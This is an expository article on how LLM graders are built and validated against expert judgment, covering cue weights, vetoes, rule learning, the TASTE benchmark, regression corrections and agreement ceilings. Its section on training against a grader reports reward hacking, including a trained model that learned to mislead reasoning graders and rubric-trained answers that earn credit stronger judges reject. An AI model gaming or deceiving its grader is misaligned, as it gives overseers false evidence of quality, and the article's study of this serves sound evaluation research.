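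Giving a cue the wrong sign makes a grader agree less with the expert, even when the cues correlate positively. For example, if an expert says that thorough answers are better but marks long ones down, a grader that rewards length will raise the score of every long answer when the expert would lower it.

Omitting a cue does less harm if the remaining cues are positively correlated with it. A grader that never checks accuracy will still tend to favour accurate answers if they are also clearer and better organised. If accurate answers are duller or harder to read, the grader will tend to favour inaccurate ones, which explains the −.64 in the table.

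Some rules are vetoes rather than weighted sums, such as failing any answer that recommends a fatal dose. In a weighted sum, a dangerous answer still gains points for clarity and completeness, and if four items have equal weights, it can outscore a safe but clumsy answer. A developer can imitate the veto by giving safety more points than all the other items together. This ranks every dangerous answer below every safe one, but the developer would only know to do it if the expert had said that safety works this way.

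Dawes partly defended weighted sums for cases where a candidate must pass a cut-off on each of two qualities and the available scores measure both with error. The more error there is, the closer the best dividing line between passes and fails comes to the straight line a weighted sum would draw. A sum may therefore do well enough when a veto depends on something vague, such as "adequate leadership". But a fatal dose stated in plain text is easy to read, so measurement error gives little reason to replace that veto with a sum.

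### Why strong candidates bring out the errors

Cues that correlate positively across all applicants can correlate negatively among the few still in contention. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) uses graduate admissions as an example. Nobody needs weights to choose between an applicant with high test scores and high grades and one with low scores and low grades. The difficult choices are among applicants who are high on one and low on the other. Once the committee removes everyone whom another applicant beats on both, any remaining applicant with better scores than another must have worse grades.

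McClelland estimated that the correlation between two cues typically lies between −.7 and −1 among the remaining options. At a correlation of −.93, equal weights would explain only about 12% of the variance in the evaluations of someone whose true weights were .75 and .25.

Choosing the wrong option often loses less value than such figures suggest, because the option that equal weights select may be nearly as good as the best one. In one of McClelland's examples, with a moderate trade-off and the same true weights, equal weights choose an option worth 90% of the best one, while reversed weights choose one worth only 60%. A developer who just needs a good answer may accept the 90% option, but it is still an error if the grader has to reproduce the expert's verdict.

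Dawes and McClelland drew different lessons from the same decision. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted ammunition that would stop an attacker more reliably, and critics feared it would cause worse injuries. Policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give each concern, so the psychologists Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights and had ballistics experts rate the bullets. The city adopted the bullet this method selected, which stopped attackers better and caused less injury than the one then in use. Dawes counted the case as a success for equal weights.

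McClelland calculated how much value someone with a firm view about the weights could lose by using equal ones. Only three of the 80 bullets could rank first, whatever weights were given to stopping power and avoidance of injury. Someone who gave stopping power a weight of .7 would get 65% of the possible value from the bullet chosen with equal weights. The two accounts are compatible because equal weights can improve on the existing choice and still get a particular person's choice wrong.

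In McClelland's examples, putting the weights in the right order removed most of the loss. An automobile club had weighted 11 features of 24 cars. Equal weights selected a car that scored 59 points on the club's own scale, while the best car scored 68. Weights based only on the club's ranking of the features selected the best car. Stillwell and Edwards, in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, also recommended rank weights to avoid the pitfalls of equal weights.

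In the table of four cues, rank weights still reach .95 even when the cues correlate −.3, but the figure falls to .71 if the expert swaps her top two cues. The family doctors' rankings matched their captured weights only moderately. A developer can measure how much this matters by applying each plausible set of weights to the answers that no other answer beats on every cue, and counting how often the winner changes.

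Close candidates are also harder to compare for other reasons. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated .47 with reference scores overall, but only .27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scored answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Wrong weights are one possible cause, and ties are another, since GPT-5 gave the same score to two-thirds of the pairs. A grader validated on a mixed set of cases may therefore be less reliable when used to choose among similar ones.

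### Training against a grader

Developers also use graders to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Any difference between the grader's weights and the expert's affects which answers the model learns to write. Suppose the model can gain one step on each of the last three cues by giving up one step on the first. This trade raises the score by .50 under equal weights but lowers it by .20 under the expert's captured weights. Training with the equal-weight grader would favour the trade, even if such answers were rare when the developer first tested the grader.

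In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models are trained against a grader that already agrees well with its standard. They used a large model as the reference grader and trained smaller graders to match its scores. One small grader reached an agreement of .88 (1 is perfect) on a fixed set of answers. They then trained other models against the small graders. When the graders scored answers without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually earned the highest possible score from them, but the reference grader's scores for the same answers fell. Larger graders only delayed the fall. Giving a grader rubrics written by the reference model raised its agreement to .90 but did not prevent the problem.

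Graders that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the models trained against them also scored well with the reference grader. But when Liu and colleagues read one such model's answers, they found that it had learned to mislead graders instead of doing the task. Because the reference grader was a language model, the study can't show how far the answers moved from any expert's judgment. The graders also made errors of every kind, not just wrong weights. The study is still strong evidence that agreement on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee agreement on the answers that training produces.

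In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues came closer to separating misread cues from faulty rubrics. They trained a model on medical and science questions and compared the grader's verdicts on rubric items with those of three stronger models. Of the medical items for which the trained model newly earned credit from a weak grader, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% later. The share stayed between 15% and 21% with a grader that agreed with the stronger models on 92% of items.

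Reading the cues more accurately did not fix the rubric. Even after training with the stronger grader, graders that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while graders that judged overall quality without the rubric preferred the original model's. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports one such case, in which about 90% of the rubric's weight went to items that reward an answer for including something. Training made the answers more complete but less concise and less accurate. The rubric-based grader preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, and graders without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The model had improved on the cues that the rubric counted and got worse on cues that it left out or counted too little.

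Some developers try to limit this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of rubric items at each training step, so the model can't keep tailoring its answers to the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training. But dropping items at random can't add one the expert never mentioned, such as conciseness. An expert who reads answers from partway through training may notice what is missing, as participants in the EvalGen study did.

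## Graders built from words compared with graders built from decisions

An expert who leaves conciseness out of her rubric still marks down long-winded answers, so her verdicts contain information missing from the rubric. A grader that learns from enough of those verdicts should reproduce her judgment more closely than one built from her rubric. With only a few verdicts, the rubric-based grader may do better, because she can write a rule for a rare case, such as an answer that recommends a fatal dose, that the sample doesn't include.

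A fair test would build both graders from the same experts, give them the same cue readings, and count how often each matches the experts' verdicts on new cases. Most published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Several measure the quality of the result instead of agreement with the experts, and a grader can improve that quality while agreeing with the experts less often.

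### Rules from experts and rules from cases

The psychologist Benjamin Kleinmuntz built one of the first graders from an expert's words. For *MMPI Decision Rules for the Identification of College Maladjustment* (1963), he recorded a skilled MMPI interpreter thinking aloud while sorting students' profiles into adjusted and maladjusted. The MMPI is the questionnaire that Goldberg's psychologists also worked from. Kleinmuntz turned the recordings into if-then rules for a computer, then revised the rules to make them more accurate, so the program's accuracy can't be credited to the expert's words alone. He judged the program mainly by how often it classified students correctly, which is a test of quality.

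If-then rules and a weighted sum can produce much the same verdicts despite their very different forms, as the case of Psychologist D suggested. Kleinmuntz later argued, with Hillel Einhorn and Don Kleinmuntz in *Linear Regression and Process-Tracing Models of Judgment* (1979), that a regression and a set of rules taken from an expert's thinking aloud can describe the same judgment at different levels of detail. Suppose a clinician checks one score and looks at a second only if the first is borderline. Over many patients, both scores affect the verdicts, and a regression summarises their effects as two weights.

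If so, the form of the grader may matter less than the numbers in it. A clinician thinking aloud may call a score "high" without saying where high begins. Whoever writes the program has to supply the cut-off, and past decisions are an obvious source.

In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set from what plant disease experts told them. A program inferred the other from about 300 already diagnosed plants, each described by 35 features such as the month and the size of the leaf spots. On new plants, the inferred rules ranked the correct disease first about 98% of the time, compared with 72% for the experts' rules.

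The correct disease was the one an expert had diagnosed, so the score measured agreement with expert verdicts. Both sets of rules used the same recorded features, so differences in how those features were read can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may have arisen when the researchers translated the experts' advice into formal rules. The task also suited learning from cases unusually well, because a plant disease has a definite cause and typical symptoms, and someone had already chosen and recorded the relevant features. Essays and research proposals have neither of these advantages.

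In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (2007), Anat Ben-Simon and Randy Bennett compared versions of e-rater, a commercial program that measures features of an essay and combines them in a weighted sum. They used essays from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government testing programme. In one version, a regression on human readers' scores set the weights. In another, two committees of writing experts set weights for the same kind of features.

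The two committees first chose very similar weights. Only one committee then saw the regression weights before settling its own, and their choices diverged. Scores based on that committee's final weights behaved much like the regression's, while the other committee's scores differed from them in many consistent ways. Ben-Simon and Bennett suggested that committees might start from the statistical weights and adjust them modestly.

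These committees were deciding how essays ought to be scored, and other people had scored the essays, so a mismatch between the committees' weights and the readers' scores isn't evidence that anyone misdescribed their own judgment. The readers' decisions also influenced the first committee's weights, much as the grader's critiques influenced Carter's final verdicts at Honeycomb. A developer who shows experts a fitted model before asking for their weights will probably get a grader that matches their decisions more closely, but can't treat those weights as an independent account of how the experts judge.

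### Tutors' interviews and tutors' replies

Language models can turn decisions into written guidance, which earlier programs could not do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares guidance drawn from expert tutors' interviews with guidance a language model inferred from the tutors' replies to pupils.

Cho and colleagues drew on 700 online conversations in which tutors helped children in the first to fifth grades with mathematics. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. The researchers who collected the conversations had asked expert tutors what they would have written instead. They had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned the interviews into a three-step guide. To make the guide based on behaviour, Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with the novice's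 and the expert's reply to each mistake, and asked it to list the steps in the experts' thinking.

GPT-4o then replied to the mistakes in 122 new conversations, using one guide at a time. It also scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the three scores were averaged into an overall score. The table gives each average as a gain over GPT-4o's replies without a guide.

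| Source of the replies | Gain over GPT-4o without a guide |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the guide from interviews | .47 |
| GPT-4o with a guide it wrote without seeing any conversations | .43 |
| GPT-4o with a guide from conversations, limited to three steps | .62 |
| GPT-4o with a guide from conversations, any number of steps | .72 |
| The expert tutors themselves | .04 |

The unrestricted guide from conversations beat the interview guide by .246 points, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Cho and colleagues see this as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. But GPT-4o's own guide, written without seeing the experts' replies or interviews, did about as well as the interview guide. This weakens the case that the interviews captured something special about these experts.

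The last row of the table matters most for anyone building a grader, because the experts' own replies scored only .04 above those GPT-4o wrote with no guide. A guide that made GPT-4o reply exactly as the experts did would therefore have scored near the bottom of the table. GPT-4o's replies scored well above the experts' with all four guides, so the study measured quality as rated by a language model, and the highest-scoring guide may not have been the most faithful to the experts.

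The conversation guide's advantage over the interview guide was clearest in tone. Replies written with it scored .448 higher for caring and .119 higher for sounding human. They also scored .170 higher for usefulness, but that difference could be due to chance. The format of the guides may explain much of this. With the interview guide, the tutor chooses a strategy and an intention from lists of ten options each, and encouraging the pupil is one of those options. In the conversation guide, the second step is to acknowledge the pupil's effort and the last is to give positive reinforcement. Testing whether the source or the format made the difference would require rewriting the interview guide as equally concrete steps.

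Generic advice also did well. Cho and colleagues replaced the guide built from conversations with tips for tutors in any subject, taken from two university web pages, and the overall scores did not differ significantly. The guide scored higher than the tips on usefulness, by .40 and .60, while one set of tips scored higher on caring. The guide therefore seems to contain some knowledge about teaching mathematics. It is less clear that the interviews had missed this knowledge, since the guides built from conversations and from interviews did not differ reliably on usefulness.

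In a second experiment, Cho and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with novices recruited online. They showed most of them one of the guides and had each write five replies. They kept results from 456 participants, roughly 90 in each group. Replies written with the guide from conversations came .517 points closer to the experts' scores than replies written with the interview guide. Again, the clear difference was in caring, not usefulness. About 60% of the replies written with the guide from conversations began with a phrase such as "Great job", compared with about 40% for the guide GPT-4o had written without conversations.

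To check GPT-4o's scoring, eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies. Their average ratings ranked the replies much as GPT-4o had, with a rank correlation of .71 overall, .79 for caring, .54 for usefulness and .53 for sounding human. GPT-4o's scores for usefulness, where the two guides did not differ reliably, are less trustworthy than its scores for caring. Using another company's model as the scorer gave similar results, as did repeating the whole procedure with two newer Claude models. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, replies based on the interview guide instead scored higher than those based on the guide from conversations.

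Guides based on one to three conversations produced replies that scored near or below the experts'. With more conversations, the scores rose above the experts' and then levelled off. A developer with very few recorded decisions may therefore do better to interview the expert.

The study tested tutoring, so it can't show how well either guide would work in a grader. Its data could provide a first test, though, because each mistake has one reply from a novice and one from an expert. A researcher could give graders different guides and have them predict how expert tutors would rank the two replies. This would measure agreement with experts, which the original scores did not.

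### Rubrics and examples in TASTE

*TASTE* measures agreement with experts when models judge the pairs of research proposals with the rubric, with examples of the researchers' earlier judgments, with both, or with neither. These conditions resemble a comparison of graders built from words with graders built from decisions, but they differ from one in two ways.

Baig and colleagues wrote the rubric as instructions for the researchers whose verdicts the models had to predict. They asked the researchers to imagine ranking project ideas for a four-month research fellowship. A score of 5 means an idea worthy of a full-time researcher, and a 1 means a typical idea from a language model. They told the researchers to penalise ideas that a well-known paper had already covered and to overlook fixable details such as the choice of dataset. They also suggested averaging the quality of the research question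 and the approach, unless one matters more in a particular area. A grader that follows the rubric is following the instructions given to the researchers, but nobody asked the researchers whether they had judged that way.

The examples contained words as well as decisions. Each model received 30 of the 45 questions that had prompted proposals, with three proposals per question. It also received the researchers' scores, rankings, confidence and any written comments, from before and after discussion. The test pairs came from the other questions. If the examples helped, the decisions or the comments could have been the reason.

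The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row is the average for all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Average of 19 models | 47 | 52 | 54 | 55 |

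Fable 5 scored 60%, the benchmark's headline result, with the rubric alone. Kimi K3 had the highest score in the table, 66%, with the rubric and examples together. Examples alone did better than the rubric alone for 12 of the 19 models and worse for the other seven, including Fable 5.

All of these differences are uncertain. The margin of error for a single model is about ten percentage points either way. Averaging the models reduces this error less than it seems to, because they all judged the same 92 pairs, and many proposals appear in more than one pair. The two-point gap between the averages for the rubric and the examples is too small to show which is better.

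Baig and colleagues doubted that the examples improved the models' judgment in a way that would generalise. Each model wrote a justification of about 100 words for every verdict, and these often relied on simple shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. For the benchmark, the team therefore chose the version with only the rubric.

But such a shortcut isn't obviously wrong for copying a particular expert. A researcher's liking for certain techniques is part of that researcher's policy, and a regression would include it too if someone had listed it as a cue. One researcher judged 38 of the 92 pairs and a second judged another 27, so knowing these two people's tastes could help on most of the benchmark. The shortcut would fail with a new researcher or an unfamiliar technique. The models' justifications are also uncertain evidence of what the models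 did, since graders often leave real influences out of their explanations.

Without examples, the models had no way to distinguish one researcher's taste from another's. Baig and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt with the rubric, one asking for a particular researcher's verdict and one asking for the model's own opinion. The 19 models averaged 52% with each version. Opus 5 scored 11 points higher when it gave its own opinion, while other models scored lower.

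#### Failing to follow the rubric

In the clearest failure in *TASTE*, models kept rewarding proposals for answering the question that had prompted them, despite instructions in the rubric not to. This failure has little to do with whether experts can describe their judgment.

Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, the model got only about four of the remaining 18 pairs right, compared with the nine expected from guessing. A score that low suggests that the model had a consistent preference that often opposed the researchers'. The gain from hiding the question supports this explanation, but 18 pairs are too few to confirm it.

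A developer can fix this kind of error by removing the distracting text, without changing the rubric. Swapping the order of the proposals also shifted the models' stated probabilities, by up to 25 percentage points. Models whose probabilities shifted more tended to score lower, even though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, but it didn't consistently help the other models.

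#### How close the humans were

The human figure of 77% needs to be interpreted as carefully as the models' scores. For most pairs, the two proposals came from different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore randomly selected a score for each proposal from those given by researchers who had not discussed that proposal with the person whose verdict counted, then checked which proposal had the higher score. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

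Both figures compare one researcher with another, so neither is a ceiling on agreement. A researcher who judged the same proposals again a month later might agree with the first verdicts more often than a colleague would, or less often. *TASTE* includes no repeat judgments of this kind, so nobody knows how closely a perfect grader could match these researchers.

The models also worked alone, while the researchers they were compared with had help from one another. The researchers read 15 proposals in 90 minutes, about six minutes each, and then spent an hour discussing them in pairs. Before the discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement was clearly above chance only after discussion, and only when the researcher felt strongly confident.

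Four proposals influence the results heavily because each appears in ten pairs, the maximum that Baig and colleagues allowed. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, which narrows the gap from 17 points to about eight. With so few pairs, the true gap could be larger or smaller.

Newer models did not reliably agree more with the researchers. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 both came out in July 2026, but Kimi K3 scored 59% while Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, below the 56% of the much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score, 41%. One low score on 92 pairs may be bad luck, but a grader can also score below chance by consistently rewarding something the experts ignore or dislike.

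Other evidence suggests that such scores don't reflect a general lack of research ability. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a different part of research taste by its results. On eight AI research tasks, a model designed experiments one after another, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power that the best human expert on each task needed to reach the same score (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't conflict with the *TASTE* results, because designing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals, and *TASTE* did not test Opus 5.5. But a model that disagrees with experienced researchers may still do good research, and *TASTE* doesn't measure whether it does.

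### Letting a regression set the score

A developer can combine words and decisions in one grader. In one such design, a language model writes an assessment, and a regression fitted to human verdicts sets the final score. The assessment still shows readers what the model detected, and the regression corrects the usual differences between the model's scores and people's.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a method of this kind called Bridge. It assumes that each answer has an underlying score Z_h, which represents human preference. The LLM grader has its own underlying score Z_l, which depends on Z_h and on other features X of the answer, such as its length or formatting:

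Z_l = β × Z_h + γ × X

Here β is how strongly the grader's score responds to human preference, and γ is how much it responds to each feature beyond what human preference would justify. Rearranging the formula gives the corrected score:

Z_h = (Z_l − γ × X) / β

To fit the formula, a developer first finds how likely the grader is to give each rating. If the grader answers immediately, the developer can take these probabilities directly from the language model. If it reasons first, the developer runs it several times and counts how often it gives each rating, because the reasoning in any single run pushes the rating in one direction. The developer then converts the probabilities into Z_l and fits a logistic regression that predicts the human ratings from Z_l and X. The regression also estimates the cut-offs between adjacent human ratings.

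Suppose a grader gives an answer an 80% chance of passing, which is a Z_l of 1.39 on the regression's log-odds scale. By the regression's estimate, the grader adds .5 more than people do for every extra 100 words, and this answer is 200 words longer than average. With β at 1 and the human cut-off at 0, subtracting 1.00 for the extra length gives a corrected score of .39, or a 60% chance that a person would pass the answer.

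Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six LLM graders on two sets of human judgments, and its corrected scores agreed with people better than the graders' own scores did. The method needs only a small number of human labels and no access to the language model's internals. It also produces a confidence interval for each γ, so a developer can test whether the grader favours long answers more than people do.

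Bridge improved predictions even when Maia Polo and colleagues left out the features and corrected only the scale. This correction can raise a pass mark that is too lenient or reduce a grader's overconfidence. But as long as β is positive, it can't change how the grader ranks the answers. If the grader ranks the wrong answer in a pair higher, only the features can reverse the verdict, and only if the right feature is among them.

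The method mainly assumes that the grader's score already reflects most of what people care about. If the score doesn't reflect an expert's veto on dangerous advice, adjusting for length or formatting will not fix that. The human judgments in these tests came from many people, so the corrections describe typical differences between a grader and the public. To copy one expert, a developer would have to fit the regression to that expert's verdicts.

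Another combination discards the model's overall score. The model reads each cue separately, and a regression on the verdicts sets all the weights. This is Einhorn's "expert measurement and mechanical combination" with a language model replacing the pathologists. The refitted weights in *JudgeProfile* are an example.

Both combinations lose some of the appeal of written reasons. The regression may fail an answer even when the critique supports passing it, and an expert who reads the critique won't find a sentence that explains the failure. Developers can reduce this problem by showing the correction next to the critique, for example "one point off for length". The expert can then object to the deduction, although changing it means changing a coefficient that came from her own verdicts.

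### A three-way test

None of these studies compares all three approaches on the same new cases: an expert's stated weights, weights inferred from her verdicts, and an LLM grader built from her written reasons. Michalski and Chilausky come closest for rules, and Ben-Simon and Bennett for weights, but neither study had a grader that could read an explanation. Cho and colleagues had one but measured the quality of its replies, not how closely it matched the expert's judgments. *TASTE* measured that match, but its rubric came from people other than the experts it was trying to reproduce, and its examples mixed stated reasons with decisions.

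The test itself would be fairly simple to run. An expert would judge several hundred cases and write a short critique of each, then state her weights. She would also judge some of the cases a second time, which would give the agreement ceiling. Researchers would set aside part of the cases and use the rest to build five graders:

- a weighted sum with her stated weights
- a weighted sum with her captured weights
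- a language model that sees her critiques, with any mention of the verdicts removed
- a language model that sees her verdicts without the critiques
- a language model that sees both

The first two graders should use identical cue readings, so that only their weights differ. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether a language model learns more from an expert's reasons or from her decisions. Removing the verdicts from the critiques would be the hardest step, because a critique that lists three serious faults implies the verdict even if it doesn't state it. Researchers could measure how much the critiques still reveal by asking another model to guess the verdicts without seeing the cases.

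The order of the steps also matters, because an expert who has just explained hundreds of verdicts may describe her weights better than one asked at the start. The family doctors were interviewed straight after the task for this reason. Writing critiques may also change how an expert judges, so a second group should give verdicts without explaining them.

Such a test would need many more cases than *TASTE* has. Suppose two graders reach different verdicts on a quarter of the cases, and one agrees with the expert five percentage points more often than the other. Researchers would need about 780 new cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. For a difference of ten points, they would need about 190. With 92 independent pairs, the difference would have to be about 14 points for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

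## What a grader should be measured against

An expert who judges the same case twice may give two different verdicts, and a colleague may give a third. To test whether a grader reproduces expert judgment, a developer therefore has to choose what to compare it with: a new verdict from the same expert, another expert's verdict, the average of a panel's verdicts, the verdict a panel reaches after discussion, or the outcome of the case. This choice can change which grader looks best, and the best grader on one target can even be the worst on another.

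Suppose that every expert's score for a case is the sum of a view that all experts share (40% of the variance), the expert's own lasting taste (24%), and random variation from one occasion to the next (36%). The shared view correlates .60 with the outcome, while taste and random variation are unrelated to the outcome. The table shows how Expert A's earlier scores and three graders would correlate with each target. The outcome formula is a model that correlates .75 with the outcome and .50 with the shared view.

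| | A's fresh scores | Another expert's scores | Average of five other experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's earlier scores | .64 | .40 | .55 | .38 |
| Exact copy of A's lasting policy | .80 | .50 | .69 | .47 |
| Shared view only | .63 | .63 | .88 | .60 |
| Outcome formula | .32 | .32 | .44 | .75 |

A developer who tested against A's fresh scores would choose the copy of A, while one who tested against the panel would choose the shared view. The outcome formula predicts outcomes best but comes last on the other three targets, below even A's own earlier scores. Another expert is an especially unstable target, because a copy of that expert would score highest in the second column, at .80.

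### Why a copy can beat the expert's own consistency

The copy of A correlates .80 with A's fresh scores, although A's own earlier scores correlate only .64 with them. To see why, write the scores from two occasions as J_1 = T + E_1 and J_2 = T + E_2. T is what the expert's lasting policy gives, and E is random variation that is unrelated to T and equally large both times. The two sets of scores have only T in common, so

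correlation of J_1 with J_2 = Var(T) / Var(J)

A noise-free copy of the policy produces T itself, and

correlation of T with J_1 = Var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(J)) = SD(T) / SD(J)

Comparing two sets of the expert's scores gives .64, while comparing the copy with one set gives .80, the square root of .64. The second result is higher because random variation enters the comparison only once instead of twice.

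The same thing happens with pass-or-fail verdicts. If an expert gives her usual verdict on a case 90% of the time, two of her verdicts on that case match 82% of the time (.9 × .9 + .1 × .1). A grader that always gives her usual verdict matches her 90% of the time.

A grader's correlation with the expert's scores equals its correlation with her lasting policy, T, multiplied by the ceiling. If the ceiling is .80, a grader that correlates .80 with T will correlate .64 with her scores. Her own scores from two separate occasions would also correlate .64, so the grader matches her consistency even though it misses 36% of the variance in her policy. This standard is easier to meet when the expert is less consistent.

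If a grader agrees with experts more than they agree with each other, that is also weak evidence that it judges better. In the table, the shared view correlates .63 with another expert, compared with .40 between two experts, and it predicts the outcome better than A does. But it predicts well only because I assumed the shared view was useful.

If the shared view were a common misconception, unrelated to the outcome, the grader's first three correlations would stay the same, but the last would fall to zero. The same caution applies to evaluations such as those for *PRBench*, HealthBench and GDPval, which compare a grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another.

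The ceiling also depends on an expert's verdicts varying randomly between occasions. An expert who remembers her first verdicts will look more consistent than she is, which makes the ceiling too high. If she weighs considerations differently from one session to the next, a grader fitted to one session can exceed the ceiling on other cases from that session.

### How much experts waver

Researchers have measured the reliability of professionals' repeated judgments less often than its importance would suggest. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals repeated their judgments and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". The studies were concentrated in four areas: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. Average reliability differed between these areas, and between studies that tested consistency within a set of judgments and those that tested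 stability over time.

The first two rows of the table are Ashton's averages, as given in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*. The other rows come from studies described earlier.

| Judgments | Correlation with the same person's repeat judgments | Agreement ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals in all fields, average | .78 | .88 |
| Medicine, average | .73 | .85 |
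| Hoffman's two participants, rating intelligence | .836 and .876 | .91 and .94 |
| 30 family doctors, treating raised cholesterol | .48 | .69 |

For education and psychology, the meta-analysis had no such figures and assumed a reliability of .90.

Two experts often agree with each other less than one expert does with herself. The judgments of Slovic's two stockbrokers correlated only .32. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two independent committees. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* recounts that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

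Experts can be consistent and still be wrong. In the meta-analysis, expert judgments correlated on average .40 with outcomes in medicine, .39 in education, .50 in business and .22 in psychology. If a doctor's judgments have a retest correlation of .73 and correlate .40 with the outcome, a copy of the doctor without the random variation would correlate about .47 (.40 divided by .85, the square root of .73), which leaves most of the gap from a perfect correlation.

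*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes two research traditions that define expertise differently. One usually identifies experts by their colleagues' opinions, as when firefighters say a fire would have spread less under a different captain. The other compares experts' predictions with those of formulas. Kahneman and Klein agree that intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. An expert's confidence does not reliably show that either condition holds. People who judge research proposals may have their colleagues' respect but seldom learn how the rejected projects would have turned out, so the judgments a grader copies from them are supported more by reputation than by a record of accuracy.

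### The same omission, scored 1 and 8

The Thai bar study shows why another expert's verdict can be a poor target even when nobody has misread anything. Three examiners and 26 LLM graders scored the same 15 essay answers, using the same official rubric and model answers. Three of the essay answers, including the one described earlier, reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Examiner A gave them 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8.

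The rubric allows 0 to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but it doesn't specify which range applies when a citation is missing. Examiner A was strict on all three answers, which looks more like a consistent standard than a mistake, but nobody asked the examiners to regrade the answers, so this is unconfirmed.

These three answers account for most of the examiners' disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was .36 for the examiners on all 15 answers and .73 without those three. For three leading LLM graders, it was .77 and .79, respectively. The graders agreed more than the examiners on the full set because they interpreted the gap in the rubric the same way. Of the 26 graders, 22 gave the disputed answers scores close to those from B and C, and none consistently scored them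 as A did.

The best grader therefore depends on the examiner. The table gives correlations over the 15 answers.

| | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | | .61 | .43 |
| Examiner B | .61 | | .75 |
| Kimi K2.6 | .75 | .57 | .77 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | .58 | .83 | .69 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | .67 | .32 | .44 |

Kimi K2.6 agreed with examiner A more than any other model did, but it ranked 12th for agreement with examiner B, where GPT-5.5 Pro ranked first. With only 15 answers, some of these differences are probably due to chance. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee similar scores. Kimi K2.6's scores correlated with A's more closely than either of the other examiners' did, yet it gave the disputed answers an average of 5.2 points, compared with A's 1.3.

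Averaging the examiners' scores doesn't resolve their disagreement. On one answer, they gave 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3. The three leading graders gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, close to a score that no examiner thought the answer deserved.

### What averaging does to the figures

Averaging a panel's scores removes some of each rater's individual variation, and this purely statistical effect also makes graders look better. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two clinically trained raters score 60 chatbot replies to people in distress. On whether a reply endorsed the person's own interpretation of events, the raters' weighted kappa with each other was only .40, while two LLM graders reached .63 and .65 with the raters' average. Because of the averaging, Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the graders outperformed the raters.

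The size of this effect follows from the correlations. Suppose n experts' scores vary equally and correlate c with one another, and a grader correlates r with each expert. Averaging leaves the grader's covariance with the scores unchanged but reduces their standard deviation, so the grader's correlation with the average is

r / √([1 + (n − 1)c] / n)

If two experts' scores correlate at .40 with each other, a grader whose scores correlate at .54 with each expert's will correlate at about .64 with their average. With five such experts, the same grader would correlate at about .75 with the average. Weighted kappa is not quite a correlation, so this calculation only approximates the effect in the study. It suggests that the graders may still have agreed with each rater somewhat more than the raters agreed with each other, but the raters' .40 has a 95% confidence interval from .04 to .64.

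The graders looked worse on questions where the raters agreed closely. On whether a reply comforted the person, the raters' agreement with each other was .80. The graders' agreement with the raters' average was .67 and .72, even though using an average should have raised those figures.

A fair comparison measures experts and graders against the same target. A researcher can compare each expert with the average of the other experts, then compare the grader with those same averages. With two experts, the researcher can only report the grader's agreement with each one separately.

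### What discussion changes

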